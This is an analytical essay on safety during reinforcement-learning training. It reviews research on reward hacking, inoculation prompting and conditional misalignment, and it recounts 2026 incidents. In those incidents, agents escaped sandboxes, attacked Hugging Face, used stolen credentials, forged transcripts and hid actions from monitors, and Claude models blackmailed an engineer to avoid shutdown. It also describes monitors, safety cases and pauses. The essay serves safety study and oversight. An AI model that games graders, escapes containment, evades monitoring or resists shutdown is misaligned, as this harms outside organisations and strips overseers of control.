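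A KL penalty toward the reference model may affect how visible the cheating is. In a small follow-up, Golechha, Black and Bloom compared one run with the penalty and one without. Both models learned to hack, but the written reasoning of the model trained with the penalty did not match what it did. One possible reason is that the model incurs no penalty for leaving a long stretch of honest-looking reasoning unchanged, and can then earn the reward by changing only a short final answer. Two runs are too few to establish this, but a developer who adds the penalty for safety should check that it has not made the reasoning less informative.

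### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a developer cannot remove training data that rewards cheating, another option is to change what the model learns from it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training prompts to behave in the unwanted way, such as by hard-coding answers to pass the tests. After training, they prompt the model without that instruction.

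A model should learn little from an example it would have produced anyway. Suppose a model hard-codes its answer with probability 0.01 on an ordinary prompt and 0.9 when the prompt tells it to. Training on a hard-coded example raises the log-odds of that behaviour at a rate proportional to 1 minus its probability. That factor is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so the instruction reduces the rate to about a tenth.

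Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation in four supervised fine-tuning settings where the examples taught both a useful skill and a bad habit. One set contained maths problems in which the user's own guess was always right, so a model could learn either to solve the problems or just to agree with the user. Inoculation reduced the bad habits without much loss of skill. Irrelevant changes to the prompt had a much smaller effect. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally reduced it more when used in training.

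Inoculation requires the developer to know in advance which behaviour to ask for. Wichers and colleagues also found that it sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful requests, and that longer training could weaken the protection. Their experiments did not include RL, where the evidence is thinner. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt while training Olmo-7B by RL. Asking the model to hack produced the most misconduct on average, although inoculation is meant to reduce it. However, the rates were low and the error bars wide, and Golechha and colleagues agree that little can be concluded from them.

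A more serious problem is that the bad behaviour may remain. Jan Dubiński and colleagues, in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), examined inoculation and two other remedies: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, and training on good examples afterwards. After any of the three, a model could look well behaved in standard tests but show the same broad misconduct as an untreated model when something in the context triggered it. They also found the triggers hard to predict.

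Ordinary testing can easily miss this. If a trigger appears in 1 of 1,000 requests and the model misbehaves in 20% of those, a test of 1,000 typical requests will find no misbehavior about 82% of the time. With inoculation, prompts that resemble the training instruction are likely to be risky, but nobody can say in advance how close the resemblance has to be. The remedies lower the overall rate of misconduct, so they may still be worth using, but a clean result on standard tests is only weak evidence that they worked.

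Training documents, like prompts, can give a model permission to reward hack. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then rewarded the models for cheating on impossible programming problems. The paper reports that this did not inoculate them against emergent misalignment. The documents present hacking as acceptable in general, whereas an inoculation prompt requests it in a particular task.

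### Rewarding good conduct

If misconduct can spread from a narrow source, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of an RL run's ordinary data with conversations in which the model is rewarded for 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risk. A language model wrote the conversations and the criteria for grading each one. In one example, a user wants to rush out a firmware update to 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit, and a good answer limits the update to a few robots and includes a plan for undoing it.

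The new model did better than a model trained on ordinary data with the same amount of computation on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and other subjects. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The new model was significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on 3, in the statistical sense.

Two further runs help to explain the gains. In one, the 5% contained only health conversations, yet the model's score for avoiding hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That is a large improvement from training on an unrelated subject, though the model still hacked often. In the other, the researchers kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant gain on any of ten evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven,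 so the subject of the conversations alone does not explain the gains.

Some of the improvement comes with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Refusals cannot explain all of the improvement, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered.

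The model might also have become better at noticing tests. Sixteen of the evaluations used data from real use, where the model is less likely to notice a test, and it improved on 14 of them. Its average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gap may exist because real requests leave less room for improvement, but it would also appear if part of the gain depended on recognising a test. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not rule that out.

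They also tried to undo the training. Instructions to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average health score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the new model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice damaged the new model's conduct outside medicine much less than a comparison model's. The comparison model had not been through RL, so the extra resistance might come from RL in general.

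### Teaching the reasons

In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, so that the models had learned how to behave in conversation but not as agents. In a smaller training run they describe, the alignment data lowered the rate of such behaviour only slightly and soon stopped helping, which fits this explanation.

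Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations only reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

Three million tokens of examples that looked nothing like the test worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. In the new examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the rate was 19%.

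Training on a large set of texts about the constitution, with many stories about well-behaved AI systems, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Shallow Beliefs* used a similar technique without success, but its models were later rewarded for cheating, whereas Anthropic's documents described conduct that later training did not punish. Kutasov and colleagues report that their improvements lasted through later RL. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the improvements would survive RL with badly flawed graders.

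Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but one finding concerns RL environments. Adding tool definitions to chat-based safety tasks substantially reduced misconduct by agents, even though the tools didn't help with the user's request. Safety training may transfer better when its tasks resemble the settings where the model will work.

Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, after training on scenarios like the blackmail evaluation, had a misbehavior rate near zero on that evaluation. In situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, so the evaluation was no longer a good guide to its behavior elsewhere.

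The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* noted in June 2026 that nobody had directly compared the two companies' methods. Their published rates come from different models and tests, so they cannot settle which method works better. The rates also don't show whether the trained models care about honesty or have learned that graders reward it. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help distinguish these two possibilities. If a model stayed honest after training on documents claiming that graders no longer rewarded honesty, its honesty would depend less on being graded.

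## Safety requirements for the training run itself

Testing a finished model for dishonesty or reward-seeking comes too late to prevent harm the model caused during training. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found that models they were training or testing had got into other organisations' systems, and both companies halted parts of their RL training.

### Why a check at release can come too late

RL can only reinforce what a model does, so an agent has to run commands on a computer to learn. A sufficiently capable agent can get from that computer to real systems and do damage during training, before any safety check at release.

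The claim that agents can reach real systems used to be the weakest step in this argument, but there is now a documented case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, while a newer model, trained to work for very long periods, often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the newer model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model worked for an hour to find a hole in the sandbox, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already built on it.

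Training gives rare behaviour many more chances to occur than testing does. A run with 4,096 rollouts per step and 2,500 steps produces about 10 million rollouts. If the model escapes once in a million rollouts, the developer should expect about 10 escapes during the run. A test of 10,000 rollouts would have a 99% chance of containing none. If escaping also helps the model score well, the rate will rise during the run.

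Developers' rules have focused on release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, and also requires them during development only for models with "Critical" capability. The risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A model that a company builds only for research may never undergo a release check.

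### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents escaped through the server that supplied their software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private code and data. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

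METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised on the package server. About 700 joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 such tasks among the benchmark's 898, and that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

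OpenAI and METR differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to steal. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the secret string for any task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had no such check on transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the string and passed. METR's account fits reward-seeking better than an account of simple theft does, because the agents' behaviour depended on a false belief about their grader.

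### What happened in training and what in evaluation

The attack happened during evaluation, but some earlier and later events happened in training.

| Date in 2026 | Event at OpenAI | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents with missing files probed the package server, left each other notes and tried a stranger's Hugging Face credentials | Training |
| 26 May | Agents gained unauthorised internet access through the package server | Not stated |
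| 26 June–5 July | Agents took control of the package server | Evaluation |
| 8–13 July | Agents built a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Evaluation |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Evaluation |
| September | An agent reached a public chatbot | Training |

The May events are minor compared with the attack, but they directly support the argument about training. Two months before the attack, an agent in a training run used someone else's credentials on another company's website.

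OpenAI also traces the July behaviour to RL. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw that let it copy the library, submitted the copy and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded. On a broken task like this one, only rollouts that depart from the intended method can earn reward. OpenAI searched the records of runs that had contributed to the research model and found that cheating and probing of infrastructure had increased during training. Unauthorised communication between agents was about as common at the end as at the start, but it had become more serious. The model had also trained while the first message board existed.

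This explanation is plausible, and the policy gradient would increase the rate of probing if probing earned reward. But OpenAI does not compare the run with one where probing earned no reward, so the model's growing ability could account for part of the increase. METR did not check this explanation because the training incidents were outside the scope of its investigation.

Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents provides weaker evidence that RL was the cause. Four Claude models gained access to real systems during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic found examples of this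 biased reasoning in RL transcripts, but they did not become more common during training, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. A scan of about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments, found no other incident as severe.

### Poor containment or a fault of RL?

These incidents may reflect flaws in sandboxes more than flaws in RL. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. On this view, developers should fix their sandboxes but do not need to change the training method.

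Better containment would probably have prevented the outside damage in all of these cases. But after OpenAI rebuilt the package server on 6 July and closed the routes it knew about, its agents reached the internet by 8 July through a different, previously unknown flaw. The behaviour can also persist when a model cannot reach the outside world. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

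When the answer to a task lies outside the sandbox, a model can earn reward by exploiting a hole in the sandbox instead of solving the task. Each success trains the model to look for more holes, so a developer who relies on the sandbox alone may be training the model to break out of it.

### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped all training of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 18 August, it argued in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. By then, OpenAI had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The largest run began on 28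 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic announced in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. The RL pause was narrower than OpenAI's because it depended on the environment and not on the model.

OpenAI paused training again in September after the agent in training reached the chatbot. This time it also paused evaluations and other uses of its most capable models with tools. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India gave 20 September, which would mean OpenAI responded much faster. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*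 (2026), OpenAI first had teams of agents try to break out, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

OpenAI was still training under these restrictions in late 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, calls training without live internet access the responsible approach and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt research workloads within 35 seconds.

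Pauses take money and time. Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research, and about 20% more computing for the model use that OpenAI monitors. Some of the delayed work was safety research, which OpenAI prioritized for secured environments. A developer that pauses alone can also fall behind its competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If a less careful developer takes the lead as a result, the pause could increase the overall risk.

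OpenAI has not quantified that disadvantage. The 2026 pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the pauses are weak evidence either that pausing is ruinous or that a company would accept a six-month pause.

### What a run would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them in terms of deployment, but the definition from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also includes training.

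OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it may be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the individual guidelines, which cover RL training but not the later use of the model.

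OpenAI wants people and AI agents to review the training tasks so that the run does not reward hacks. A random sample checked by people who did not build the tasks would be a better test than a count of reviewed tasks, which is weak evidence. If they find no faults in 300 tasks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the tasks are faulty. But a sound task can become impossible during the run if a tool or network connection fails, so reviewers also need to check samples from rollouts during training.

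Graders should penalise attempts to exploit the environment. The evidence that this works would be a low rate of exploits, measured by a separate monitor that has no influence on the reward. METR found that agents that thought they would lose credit for cheating researched ways to forge their transcripts. This happened during evaluation, so it does not show that penalties in training taught them to do this, but it does show that an agent may try it when it expects a penalty.

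Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. Counting mentions of tests in the model's reasoning is not enough, because a model can recognise a test without saying so, and a claim to be in a test does not establish what the model believes. Experiments that vary the evidence that a situation is real would support a safety case better than a count. In one, Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

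Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, since penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to disguise it. This is the easiest guideline to verify, because an auditor can inspect what each grader receives and plant a marker in the reasoning to see whether it reaches one. Verification matters because developers can break the rule by accident. According to an online repost, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some RL runs had accidentally included the chain of thought in the reward, against its own policy. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI reported no clear sign that their reasoning had become less informative, and asked Redwood, Apollo Research and METR to review its analysis.

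Under this rule, a grader given only the actions will miss exploits that only the reasoning reveals. Developers can also still put indirect pressure on the reasoning. If a developer keeps discarding environments or checkpoints after reading suspicious reasoning, the models that survive may be the ones whose reasoning looks clean. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty in every update, but a safety case should report how often environments or checkpoints are discarded for this reason.

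OpenAI proposes testing containment by having checkpoints from the training run attack the sandbox and every service the model can access. The evidence that containment holds is a record of serious attempts that failed. This evidence goes out of date quickly because a later checkpoint may succeed where an earlier one failed, so the developer has to repeat the tests as the model improves.

OpenAI also recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them afterwards, but this wouldn't protect an investigation from transcripts that were false when written. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully made one command look like another in places, though always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. An independent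 record of the commands the sandbox actually ran would help settle such questions.

Finally, a live monitor should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Because that was a known case, catching new, deliberately planted cases would be better evidence. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had concluded that the systems were simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

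A monitor that catches nearly everything will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 rollouts, a run of 10 million would produce 10,000 false alerts, and staff who see that many may start to dismiss them. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents' message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. An automatic pause would take that decision away from people under pressure to keep the work going, provided they cannot easily switch it off.

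### Who checks the evidence

Most of the checking is internal. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision. The November 2026 post adds oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and says only that the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations. The company therefore decides whether a paused run can continue, even though it loses money during the pause.

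In October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood reported several vulnerabilities that OpenAI had missed in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

These reviewers depend on the company's cooperation. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood staff spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting choices. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for the kind of access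 that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary.

Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. These terms could allow METR to examine how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes this as one of the central questions METR wants such investigations to answer.

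In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that OpenAI's guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a great improvement. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Shared standards would partly address the objection to pausing alone if they applied to every leading developer and someone enforced them.

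By December OpenAI was proposing that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross a set level of capability. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how it would be enforced and what role governments would play. To set the levels, OpenAI favours a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that this measure is hard to compare across labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, which is much of what RL adds. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.
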